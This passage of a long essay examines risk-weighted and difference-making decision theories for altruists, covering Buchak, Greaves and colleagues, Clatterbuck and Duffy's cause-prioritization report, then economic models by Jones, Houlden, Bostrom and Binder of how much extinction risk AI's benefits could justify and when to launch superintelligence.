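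Her choices also depend on how she groups her bets. Suppose she can bet one unit of welfare at even money, with a 60 percent chance of winning. One bet scores −0.28, the same as survival in the simplified illustration, so she refuses it. Seven independent bets together score about −0.03, so she refuses those too, but eight score about 0.06, and she accepts. If she scores each of the eight bets by itself, she refuses them all, even though she would accept them as a package.

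Buchak answers that the formula applies to final outcomes, so the agent should consider all her bets together. But then she can't evaluate any of them without accounting for every other risk she will face, and for a planner concerned with total welfare that includes every risk in the universe. The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have raised this problem. The earlier result about background uncertainty is part of it, since an agent who is very unsure about the rest of the world should accept almost any small favourable bet. The philosopher Rachael Briggs has likewise objected that Buchak's agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak rejects this objection in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

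If the risk function squares probabilities, it makes no difference whether an agent evaluates repeated rounds of Cowen's game separately or together, because squaring the chance of winning every round is the same as squaring the chance for each round and multiplying. The theory still doesn't prevent ruin. If the chance of winning were 75 percent, each round would multiply the score by 0.75² × 2, or 1.125. The agent would commit to ten rounds in advance despite a 94 percent chance of destroying everything, and she would prefer eleven. Squaring raises the chance of winning she requires before she plays, but if that chance is met and value has no ceiling, she always prefers to add another round.

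### Which outcome is worst

Whether a risk-averse agent has a stronger reason than a risk-neutral one to prevent extinction depends on how she ranks extinction among the possible outcomes. Buchak compares three programmes with the same expected benefit. "Existential insurance" lowers the chance of a terrible event, a steady programme slightly improves ordinary life, and an "existential lottery ticket" raises the chance of something wonderful. Suppose a terrible event worth −100 and a wonderful one worth 100 each have a 5 percent chance, life is otherwise worth 0, and each programme adds 1 unit of expected value. For an agent who squares probabilities, insurance adds 1.91, the steady programme adds 1.00 and the lottery ticket adds 0.11. If extinction is the terrible event, she therefore has a stronger reason to prevent it than a risk-neutral agent has.

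If some futures are worse than extinction, her priorities change. Suppose that a miserable future is as bad as a happy one is good, and that survival must lead to one or the other. An agent who squares probabilities then prefers survival to extinction only if the chance of a happy future is at least 71 percent. She needs the same chance of winning to play Cowen's game, because in both cases she gives up a certain outcome for a gamble in which she could gain as much as she could lose.

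An optimist passes that test easily, but she should still care more about preventing misery than a risk-neutral planner does. Suppose the future has a 70 percent chance of being happy, a 20 percent chance of ending in extinction and a 10 percent chance of being miserable. One project would cut the chance of extinction by 8 points and divide those points between the other two futures in proportion to their current probabilities. Another would move 3 points from misery to happiness. Each raises the expected value from 0.60 to 0.66. An agent who squares probabilities scores the current prospect at 0.30, the project against extinction at 0.385 and the project against misery at 0.398. She would fund either, but if she can fund only one, she chooses the project against misery, which leaves the risk of extinction unchanged.

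## Difference-making risk aversion

The agents in the last section were cautious about how good the world turns out to be. Many donors are cautious about their own contribution instead, like the one who chose a clinic over a long shot at averting a catastrophe. Let V(A, s) be the world's total value in state s if an agent does A, and V(N, s) its value if she does nothing. The difference she makes by doing A in that state is

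D(A, s) = V(A, s) − V(N, s).

If two acts make the same difference on average, an agent with difference-making risk aversion prefers the one whose possible differences are less spread out. She might maximize the expected value of a concave function of D, or put D into Buchak's formula in place of total welfare. Subtracting V(N, s) can reverse a risk-averse agent's choices, although it doesn't affect a risk-neutral agent's, as the first section explained.

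Suppose that if nobody intervenes, the world is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. A free insurance scheme would take 5 units from the good state and add 5 to the bad one, so the world would be worth 5 for certain. Someone who is risk-averse about the world's total value, which Buchak allows, wants the scheme. Someone who is risk-averse about the difference she makes refuses to set it up, because it gives her an even chance of doing 5 units of good or 5 units of harm.

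The same attitude explains why many people split their donations. Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who has $1,000 to divide between a charity that distributes bednets and one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks bednets are slightly better on average, but that each charity has a 50 percent chance of doing no good in the long run. Suppose that $1,000 does 10 units of good through bednets and 9 through deworming if the charity works, and that whether one works is independent of whether the other does. Giving everything to bednets does 5 units on average and an even split does 4.75, but splitting cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 50 to 25 percent. If Mustafa squares probabilities, he scores the split at 2.94 and bednets alone at 2.5, so he splits. Caution about the total good in the world would not lead him to do this, because the effect of $1,000 is tiny compared with his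 uncertainty about everything else.

This measure of difference at least gives people no credit merely for getting involved. In another of the paper's examples, Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a child because she wants to be the rescuer, although a passer-by could have done it better. By the definition above she has made things worse, so a desire to make a difference gives her no reason to jump. Jon, in a related case, would save six people in a severe landslide that killed 14 others, and two people in a mild one that killed one other. Oddly, though, if he wants to make the biggest difference, he should hope for the severe landslide. He can't control the landslide, so this hope never affects what he does, but caution about the difference he makes can.

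### Choosing the worse prospect

Greaves and colleagues (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) call a preference purely benevolent if it ranks one option above another exactly when the first is better. They argue that difference-making risk aversion fails this test. Their argument can be illustrated with the same world, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 if nobody intervenes.

| Act | Total in the good state | Total in the bad state | Difference made |
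|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | none |
| B | 11 | 1 | +1 or +1 |
| C | 1.5 | 11.5 | −8.5 or +11.5 |

Suppose a third act leads to totals of 1 in the good state and 11 in the bad one. It gives the same chances of the same totals as B, so someone who cares only about how good the world is should be indifferent between them. C is half a unit better than this third act in both states, so C is better than B and stochastically dominates it. But a cautious difference-maker compares a sure gain of 1 from B with an even chance of losing 8.5 or gaining 11.5 from C. If she squares probabilities, she scores C at −8.5 + 0.25 × 20 = −3.5 and chooses B.

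It takes very little caution to choose B over C. Anyone who gives an even chance a weight below 0.475, rather than 0.5, chooses B, and if C's advantage shrank towards zero, any caution at all would be enough.

In the good state, C leaves the world 9.5 units worse off than B would, and in the bad state, B leaves it 10.5 units worse off than C would. She might object that only the first of these is terrible damage, but that depends on measuring both acts against doing nothing, and the people living in the world have no reason to care about that comparison.

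Greaves and colleagues accept that morality may include more than benevolence, and they do not object to someone who maximizes the expected difference she makes. Risk-averse difference-makers never choose an act that is worse in every state. They go wrong only when each act is better in some states and worse in others, but most real choices are like that.

### What cautious givers lose together

Suppose 10,000 givers can each save one person for certain or take a 1 percent chance of saving 200. The gamble saves two people on average, but a giver who takes it will probably save nobody. If she squares probabilities, the gamble scores 0.02 and the safe option scores 1. If all the givers play safe, they save 10,000 people. If they all gamble independently, they save about 20,000, and the chance that they save fewer than 10,000 is about one in 100 million. By playing safe, each giver avoids a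 99 percent risk of saving nobody, but about 10,000 more people die than if they had all gambled. The comparison would be much less one-sided if all the gambles depended on one premise, as with the correlated projects discussed earlier.

Greaves and colleagues give an example in which difference-making risk aversion is certain to make the world worse. Rio and Renzo can each save two lives for sure while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. Together they save four lives whether both play safe or both gamble, but playing safe causes the harm twice and gambling causes none. If they are risk-averse about the difference they each make, and the harm is small enough, both play safe. They may not regret it, since one of them would have saved nobody if both had gambled.

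People with the best intentions can also fail together, for example because they misjudge what others will do or disagree about the odds. Greaves and colleagues therefore restrict their charge to cases where everyone agrees about the probabilities and every stable combination of choices is certain to turn out worse than some other combination. A combination is stable if nobody would change their own choice given everyone else's. Such cases can't arise when everyone maximizes the expected value of the same utility function. Nobody can improve on the combination with the highest expected utility by changing only their own choice, so it is stable, and no other combination is certain to be better.

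The same problem can arise for people who are cautious about the world's total, if some are more cautious than others. Greaves and colleagues admit this, and suggest either that some of these people are not fully benevolent or that the problem is due to their failure to agree on a level of caution, just as it could be due to a failure to agree on the odds. The first answer would imply that nearly every group of ordinary altruists includes people who are not fully benevolent, and the second narrows the objection to fit the conclusion. The dominance argument is stronger because it needs only one person.

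Aversion to unknown odds causes a similar loss. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of black and red balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Two people each choose an urn, and one bets on black while the other bets on red. If they choose the same urn, one ball decides both bets. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the first urn and slightly more with the second. If both choose the second urn, exactly one of them wins, so the larger number of people is certain to be saved. But each may choose the first urn because she doesn't know her chance of winning with the second.

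Rio and Renzo could avoid their loss by being cautious about the difference they make as a pair. They would then need a reason to include only two people, and if they included everyone, their view would be close to ordinary concern for how good the world is. The question of what to judge together also arises within a single life, as it did for Buchak's agent with the package of eight bets. Suppose a donor who squares probabilities faces the givers' choice 300 times. She plays safe every time if she judges each gift alone, but prefers to gamble every time if she judges her whole life together. Even then, she will be tempted to play safe on her last gift.

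### What counts as doing nothing

*Better difference-making views*, an essay by a writer sympathetic to difference-making risk aversion, objects to the standard version because it gives one option a special status. In the essay's example, a tornado will strike in one of two equally likely states if someone does nothing, and in the other state if she acts. The tornado is equally likely and equally harmful either way, but if she is averse to difference-making risk, she prefers to do nothing, because acting gives her an even chance of causing or preventing a tornado. She would still do nothing if acting also did a little good. Almost everything people do changes the weather and the lives of wild animals in ways they can't foresee, so if she counts these effects, she may never act.

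In Cowen's game, a difference-maker's choice depends on what would happen if she did nothing. If she squares the probability of the better outcome, she refuses to play at a 51 percent chance of winning. But suppose someone else is about to play, and she can stop him. Stopping him saves the Earth if he would have lost and prevents a second Earth if he would have won. Even if his chance of winning is only 30 percent, she values stopping him at −1 + 0.7² × 2 = −0.02. Doing nothing has a value of 0, so she lets him play. Someone who is risk-averse about the world's total would refuse to play and would also stop him. At 30 percent, a risk-neutral planner would stop him too.

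The essay describes a milder version among donors. Suppose a large foundation funds work to change people's diets, which might greatly help or greatly harm wild animals. A cautious donor would not fund this work. But persuading the foundation to fund something safer might prevent an enormous benefit, and by her standards that risk may count against speaking up. If she treats her current plans as the baseline, she also has a reason to keep her recurring donations unchanged, even after finding somewhat better charities.

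### Defences

Greaves and colleagues think that people with difference-making risk aversion may want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor who has saved hundreds of children has done something with her life, while one who funded work on a catastrophe that was never going to happen may feel that her sacrifice was wasted. They reply that most such donors are trying to be benevolent, and that it makes little sense to find meaning in benevolence by acting against it. This reply works against donors who want to be benevolent above all, but not against someone who openly wants a visible achievement of her own and accepts doing somewhat less good to get it.

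The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck has argued that the attitude need not be self-regarding. If a philanthropist moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects, which she thinks have a 1 percent chance of being sentient, a bystander may protest that she is almost certainly achieving nothing, even though the bystander's own life is not at stake. Clatterbuck finds it plausible that humanity should avoid wasting its efforts like this. That might justify limiting how much everyone together spends on insects, because all those donations depend on the same fact about insect minds. But a concern about humanity's wasted efforts gives the 10,000 givers no reason to play safe, because together they are almost certain to save more people by gambling.

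Clatterbuck's main practical defence is that a donor may care only about how good the world is and use the difference she makes as a guide. The donor can estimate what a bednet adds, but she has no idea how much value the world contains. People look after their own families partly for a similar reason, because they know what their families need. Clatterbuck does not claim the guide is always reliable, and she suggests checking for cases where it recommends a dominated option. Such cases can look rare, since C dominates B only if the good state, left alone, would be between 9.5 and 10.5 units better than the bad one.

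The donor's ignorance makes such cases common, however. Suppose the result of C is independent of how well the rest of the world is going, and the donor is very unsure about the rest. By Tarsney's method, C dominates B again if her uncertainty has a Laplace distribution with a scale parameter above about 100 units. A donor who cannot guess the world's total is surely at least that uncertain. Clatterbuck recognizes that cautious people should act almost as if they were risk-neutral if they count the background, but may choose dominated options if they ignore it. She suggests that one might distrust dominance when it appears only after averaging over many possible backgrounds. This means giving up stochastic dominance in the cases that matter most. The guide is safer against extreme long shots, because Tarsney's argument needs much more background uncertainty there.

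Clatterbuck also considers whether making a difference is valuable in itself. People often judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who drove just as dangerously and got home safely. If responsibility for actual results matters when things go badly, it may also matter when they go well, and then it would be reasonable to avoid acts that will probably achieve nothing. A commenter objected with the case of someone who pushes a paramedic aside to save a life himself, less competently. Clatterbuck called the objection very difficult and suggested that it might matter only that somebody makes a difference, whoever it is. That would answer the objection, but it would also remove a donor's reason to care whether the successful gift was hers.

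Her last suggestion is that improvement itself has value. Many people think that a life that starts badly and ends well is better than one with the same total happiness that starts well and ends badly. This may be true, but improvement over time differs from making a difference. A bednet that prevents a death makes a difference even if the village is no better off than it was last year.

### Repairing the view

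*Better difference-making views* proposes several ways to keep some of the risk aversion without favouring inaction. One measures each difference D in both directions, scoring an act by u(D) − u(−D), where u is the concave function. Another replaces the concave function with an S-shaped one, such as the arctangent, which flattens for both large gains and large losses.

The essay also proposes sorting each option's possible totals from worst to best before comparing them, ignoring which state each total belongs to. The agent then subtracts the sorted totals for doing nothing from the sorted totals for the option, rank by rank. In the earlier example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, B gives 1 and 11, and C gives 1.5 and 11.5. The differences are therefore 1 for B and 1.5 for C, whichever state is real. The table shows how these rules handle three of the cases above, using u(D) = 1 − e⁻ᴰ as the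 concave function where one is needed.

| Rule | Act or do nothing, with a tornado either way | B or C | One life for certain or a 1 percent chance of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | Do nothing | B | One life |
| Differences measured both ways | Indifferent | C | Gamble |
| S-shaped function | Indifferent | B | One life |
| Sorted states | Indifferent | C | Gamble, if the rest of the world is uncertain enough |

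Measuring both ways removes too much of the caution. With this function, the rule prefers a 1 percent chance of saving ten people to saving one for certain, although the gamble saves only a tenth of a person on average. If u merely counts losses double, the rule is risk-neutral. It stays cautious about gains only if u curves more sharply for gains than for losses.

The S-shaped function keeps the most from the original attitude, including its faults. It no longer favours inaction, and it gives less weight to tiny chances of enormous benefits. But it still ranks B above C, and all 10,000 givers still choose the safe option.

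Sorting respects stochastic dominance, but the sorted differences are no longer the differences the donor actually makes. Her choice also depends on the welfare of people she can't affect. If her uncertainty about the rest of the world spans far more than 200 lives, a 1 percent chance of saving 200 raises nearly every level of the sorted list by about two lives, while the safe option raises it by one, so she gambles, as a risk-neutral donor would. Leaving unaffected people out of the comparison would make her cautious again, but she could then choose dominated options again.

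The essay's remaining proposals change the baseline. An agent might compare each option with a random choice among those available, with the best or worst of them, or with every other option, as in a tournament. Her preference between two options may then depend on whether a third is available. With a random baseline, it may also depend on whether pressing a button with the left hand counts as a different option from pressing it with the right. Using every option as a baseline can even favour long shots. Suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The long shot looks slightly worse when compared with the sure option as the baseline. But the sure option looks terrible when the long shot is the baseline, because it might mean saving nearly a million fewer lives. If the two comparisons count equally, the long shot wins, although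 a risk-neutral altruist would be indifferent.

None of these repairs gives a cautious donor everything she wants. The S-shaped rule probably comes closest to what people mean when they say they want to be fairly sure of doing some good, but the main objections of Greaves and colleagues still apply to it.

### How caution reorders causes

Laura Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, estimates how much these attitudes matter in practice. She compared donations to global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes such as human extinction. For global health she modelled the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and a campaign for road safety laws. For animals she modelled campaigns to free hens from cages, machines that stun shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp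 ponds. For catastrophes she compared a speculative project, which might backfire, with a conservative one that has a better chance of a smaller effect. She assumed the benefits of preventing a catastrophe last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

She modelled aversion to the worst outcomes by applying Buchak's formula to eight possible worlds, which differ in whether hens suffer greatly, whether shrimp do, and whether a catastrophe destroys the future. For difference-making risk aversion, she and Clatterbuck applied the same formula to the change that a donation causes, so a project against catastrophe counts only if it prevents one that would otherwise have happened. A second model gives extra weight to harmful results in proportion to their size. A third counts any reduction in the probability of catastrophe as a difference, but gives more weight to pessimistic estimates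 of whether the project reduces that probability and by how much.

The table gives some of the results in orders of magnitude per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference | Averse to unknown odds of making a difference | Averse to the worst worlds | Averse to the worst worlds and to unknown odds |
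|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative catastrophe project, long-lasting benefits | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative catastrophe project, long-lasting benefits | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Speculative catastrophe project, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative catastrophe project, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Shrimp ammonia project | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
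| Shrimp stunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second column of scores assumes moderate caution. Someone this cautious would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 5 percent chance of saving 1,000, while a risk-neutral person would need a 1 percent chance. If her risk function is a power of the probability, the exponent is about 1.5, the same as for Pettigrew's cautious donor. Someone who needed only a 3 percent chance would still reject every catastrophe project in the report.

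The scores turn negative because the formula shrinks small chances of doing good and enlarges small chances of doing harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an equally bad one. A risk-neutral donor would support it, because success is a thousand times more likely than harm. With the exponent of about 1.5, the chance of success has a weight of about 0.6 in a billion and the chance of harm about 1.5 in a billion, so the donor rejects it. Since hardly any project can rule out a one-in-a-billion chance of backfiring, this kind of donor will reject almost any long shot that could do as much harm as good.

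What counts as a difference matters as much as how risk-averse the donor is. The conservative projects keep their risk-neutral scores of 4 and 2 if lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts, but they score −3 and −1 if only preventing an actual catastrophe counts. So knowing that a donor wants to be sure of making a difference is not enough to determine whether she should fund them.

The long-lasting catastrophe projects still rank highest under aversion to the worst worlds, because extinction is one of the worst outcomes in the model. Duffy left out futures worse than extinction and suggested adding them in later versions. As Pettigrew's example showed, a small chance of such futures can reverse a cautious donor's view of preventing extinction, so this column supports the catastrophe projects less strongly than it appears to.

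Cage-free campaigns do well in every column. Duffy assumed that hens have about a 90 percent chance of being sentient and, if they are, a capacity for welfare averaging 29 percent of a human's. If that capacity were only 1 to 4 percent, the campaigns would probably still beat the Against Malaria Foundation, though by less than a factor of ten. The ammonia project depends more on shrimp, and she put their chance of being sentient at only 40 percent on average. It averts the loss of about 1,500 years of healthy human life, or the equivalent, per $1,000 on average, compared with 19 for the Against Malaria Foundation. With enough aversion to making no difference, the gap falls below a factor of ten.

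Difference-making risk aversion also changes choices within a cause. The road safety campaign has about a 24 percent chance of success and is roughly as cost-effective on average as bednets, but low to moderate aversion to making no difference at least halves its value relative to bednets.

Many of the inputs are guesses, and the report ignores diminishing returns and indirect effects. Rethink Priorities has since built a larger model for a fund it launched in May 2026, which divides donations among several causes. The model scores each fund under eight attitudes to risk and six time periods, then combines 14 sets of moral and empirical assumptions. Attitudes to risk still influence the results. A very cautious donor who gives effects more than 500 years away a weight of 1 percent may still avoid some catastrophe funds, because they might make extinction more likely. The model also cuts the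 value of work outside AI by 40 percent, to allow for the changes AI may bring. Raising this cut to 90 percent moves little extra money to AI projects, partly because cautious sets of assumptions don't favour long shots.

One commenter argued that if the model counted effects on soil animals, even moderate caution would make most of the projects look worse than doing nothing. Changes in farming affect enormous numbers of ants and termites, and nobody knows whether the effect is good or bad for them. Duffy replied that the organisation has no adequate way to model such indirect effects and has left them out. Leaving them out is sensible for a practical tool, but it also keeps the results free of the bias towards inaction that *Better difference-making views* describes. A donor who took the standard version literally could not ignore those effects just because they are hard to estimate.

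## Economic models of how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify

Donors in Duffy's comparison can only slightly raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, but whoever controls a dangerous technology also has to weigh its potential benefits. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when society should continue developing AI and when it should stop. His planner is risk-neutral about total welfare, like the one who accepts Cowen's coin flip. She can still be very cautious, because the benefit of AI in his basic model is higher consumption, and each further increase in consumption adds less welfare.

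### When to switch it off

In the working-paper version (2023), Jones supposes that running an advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run it. To keep things simple, he lets everything happen at once: she faces the whole risk immediately, and if humanity survives, everyone has the higher consumption forever. Write g for the growth rate, δ for the yearly risk and u for one person's yearly utility, with today's consumption set at 1 and death at zero. She maximizes

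e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they multiply every option by the same amount.

Running the AI for one more year carries a δ chance of losing everything and raises consumption by g. The AI should therefore run until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, which here is 10. Jones takes a year of life in the United States today to be worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

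How long that takes depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, the standard measure of how sharply the utility function curves. With a coefficient of 1, utility is logarithmic and equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption. The ratio is also 6 + ln c, so it reaches 10 when ln c = 4. Consumption must therefore rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. With a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the ratio is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7. The table gives Jones's results and adds the expected utility of each choice.

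| Coefficient | Rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction | Expected utility (never starting = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | 6.70 |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% | 6.08 |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% | 6.04 |

In the first row, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to raise expected welfare by about 12 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, she should stop when the ratio reaches 5. The ratio is already 6, so she should never start, whatever the coefficient. Jones says he made up both risk figures and that both surely fall within our uncertainty.

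The answer also differs from person to person. With a coefficient of 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, someone with average American consumption would not want to run the AI at all, but someone who consumes half as much would want to run it for about 5.4 years, at a total extinction risk of 10 percent. Setting one level of risk for the whole world therefore means going against the preferences of either the rich or the poor.

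### Infinite consumption and longer lives

With a coefficient of 2, yearly utility can never exceed 7, and it is already 6. Even a singularity, meaning growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite, could raise it by only a sixth. If consumption would otherwise stay where it is, the planner should refuse any one-off extinction risk above one in seven. Unlike the ceiling discussed earlier, which limits the value of the whole future, this one limits only each person's yearly utility, so adding more people still adds welfare in full. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and a planner who uses it would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing.

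His second model compares permanently adopting AI, at a one-time risk of extinction, with never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
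| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a coefficient of 2, the limit for a singularity is 7.1 percent, which is half of one in seven because ordinary growth would deliver half of the discounted gain anyway.

Lower mortality justifies far more extinction risk than faster growth does, because the ceiling on utility from consumption doesn't limit its benefits. Jones says that deaths avoided are "in the same units" as extinction risk. By his formula, halving mortality with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 percent when the coefficient is 2, whereas raising growth from 2 to 10 percent would justify 4.9 percent.

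Much of this comes from the size of the population. Jones gives a simpler example in which the number of births is fixed and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the number of people alive, and a planner who is risk-neutral about total welfare accepts up to a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange for the longer lifespans. This is equivalent to Cowen's offer at even odds, with longer lives instead of a second Earth. The square-root agent from the first section would accept at most about a 29 percent chance.

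Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the highest extinction risk that AI's benefits could justify. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the limit for a singularity falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality. With mortality halved, his planner gives the future with AI about eleven times as much weight as the future without it, because the planner discounts less when fewer people die. Jones attributes the fall to the infinite future that extinction would destroy. But in his formula the fall also depends on consumption growing without AI, because a lower discount rate gives more weight to later years, when people would be rich anyway. If consumption would otherwise stand still, the limit is one in seven at any discount rate.

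### Growth without AI

The first model leaves out ordinary growth altogether, since consumption stops rising when the AI stops. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added growth of 2 percent a year outside the AI period and spread the risk over time. For a utility function very close to the logarithm, Houlden found that the best run falls from 37 years to 15. His setup gives a simple rule for exactly logarithmic utility. The planner should stop when

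6 + ln c + 0.02/ρ = (0.10 − 0.02)/0.01 = 8,

where ρ is her discount rate. At 4 percent she runs the AI for 15 years, with a 14 percent chance of extinction, and at 2 percent for 10 years. At 1 percent or less she never starts. With a coefficient of 2, she never starts at a discount rate of either 2 or 4 percent. So the one-in-three result, which is the best-known number in Jones's paper, depends on assuming that the world without AI stagnates.

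Houlden also asked whether to pause first. Suppose AI brings 30 percent growth and a six-month pause cuts its yearly risk of 1 percent by a tenth or a twentieth. The pause raises welfare only if the utility function curves gently and either the larger cut applies or the planner discounts the future little. In the best case it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent, and in the bad cases it lowers it by about 0.4 percent. Houlden later found an error in the code he used to calculate the ideal length of a pause. With the error corrected, pausing is optimal in some cases where it was not before. He warns against taking any of these numbers too literally.

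### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life, and only for people alive now, leaving economic growth aside. He compares AI development to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die unless medicine improves enormously.

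He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any x below 97 percent will do. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67 percent. The planner in this calculation is risk-neutral about the remaining life-years of existing people.

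Launching now or never are not the only options, however, and waiting may make the launch safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, and ρ the discount rate. Bostrom's equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + ρ).

If the risk is already lower, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents. The table applies this reasoning to a system that would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if launched today.

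| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches (no discounting) | Wait | Launch when risk reaches (3% discounting) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 37% | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, the wait is longest when progress in reducing risk is moderately fast, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch. Discounting generally lengthens the wait, since it shrinks the value of distant centuries, and it matters most when progress is slow. But it can shorten the wait if life after the launch is much better, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. If risk falls 10 percent a year and life after the launch is twice as good, 3 percent discounting cuts the wait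 from about 9.2 to 6.7 years.

Bostrom then allows for people valuing extra years less the more they already have. He takes a coefficient of 0.26 from health economics, which makes early launches somewhat less attractive. This curvature is very mild. If a life of L years is worth L^0.74, a person would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom notes that few would take an even one.

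Stronger curvature would matter a lot if the gain in lifespan were small. Suppose someone would risk her life to double its length only if the chance of success were at least 90 percent, and her utility is a power of L. She would accept only a 6 percent risk of death for an increase from 40 to 60 years, but about 42 percent for an increase from 40 to 1,400 years. Bostrom's result therefore holds even for quite cautious people, provided that superintelligence extends lives to a thousand years or more.

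His most practical suggestion comes from letting the speed of safety work vary. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can only study its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help them, so he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, slower gains for about a year, and eventually very little. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He also models tests that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing, but the tests help only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

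The old, the sick and the poor should usually want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait. Bostrom rejects the opposing view that a life is full at about 70 and further years add little. He argues that extra years are unattractive today mostly because of illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence would relieve.

### Critics of the surgery comparison

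In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper is about humanity's survival but ignores everyone not yet born, which he finds especially surprising because Bostrom helped found longtermism. He also objects that the paper considers how long and how well people live but ignores what they want. He suspects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, would respond with an expletive instead of a percentage. Bostrom also doesn't discuss consent, which a later section covers.

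Häggström expects that whenever anyone challenges the recommendations, Bostrom will disown them as mere calculations from a particular standpoint, while readers take away the message that rushing is fine. Several readers made the same complaint in an online discussion of the paper. Bostrom replied there that he doesn't think the standpoint is correct on its own. He said it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", and that it is worth knowing what each part implies. His earlier papers had worked out what follows from counting all future generations, which he thinks is even further from how governments decide. He also pointed out that this paper's title says "existing people".

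One critic answered that existing people care about the future of humanity, so a calculation that leaves this out does not measure what is good for them by their own standards. This seems to be the stronger objection, and it can change the result even if the concern is modest. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the undiscounted case with a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

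Counting the whole future changes the result much more. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the planner wants only to maximize humanity's chance of long-term survival. Superintelligence would protect against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, but launching it is also risky. The best time to launch is when the percentage by which safety work raises the chance of a successful launch each year equals the annual risk of extinction from those other dangers.

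This is Bostrom's rule with extinction in place of individual death. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner should wait until it reaches about 0.9 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes 38 years. Bostrom's planner, facing the same technology, launches at 19 percent. The two differ entirely because Bostrom's planner counts the risk of individual death while waiting, about 2.5 percent a year, and this planner counts only the far smaller yearly risk of extinction.

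In Binder's model, a government that put its yearly risk of being destroyed in a nuclear war at 1 percent would launch AI once the risk from launching fell to about 9 percent. Binder concluded that publishing a safety technique that cut this risk from 12 to 8 percent could make the world less safe, because the government might then launch when it would otherwise have waited.

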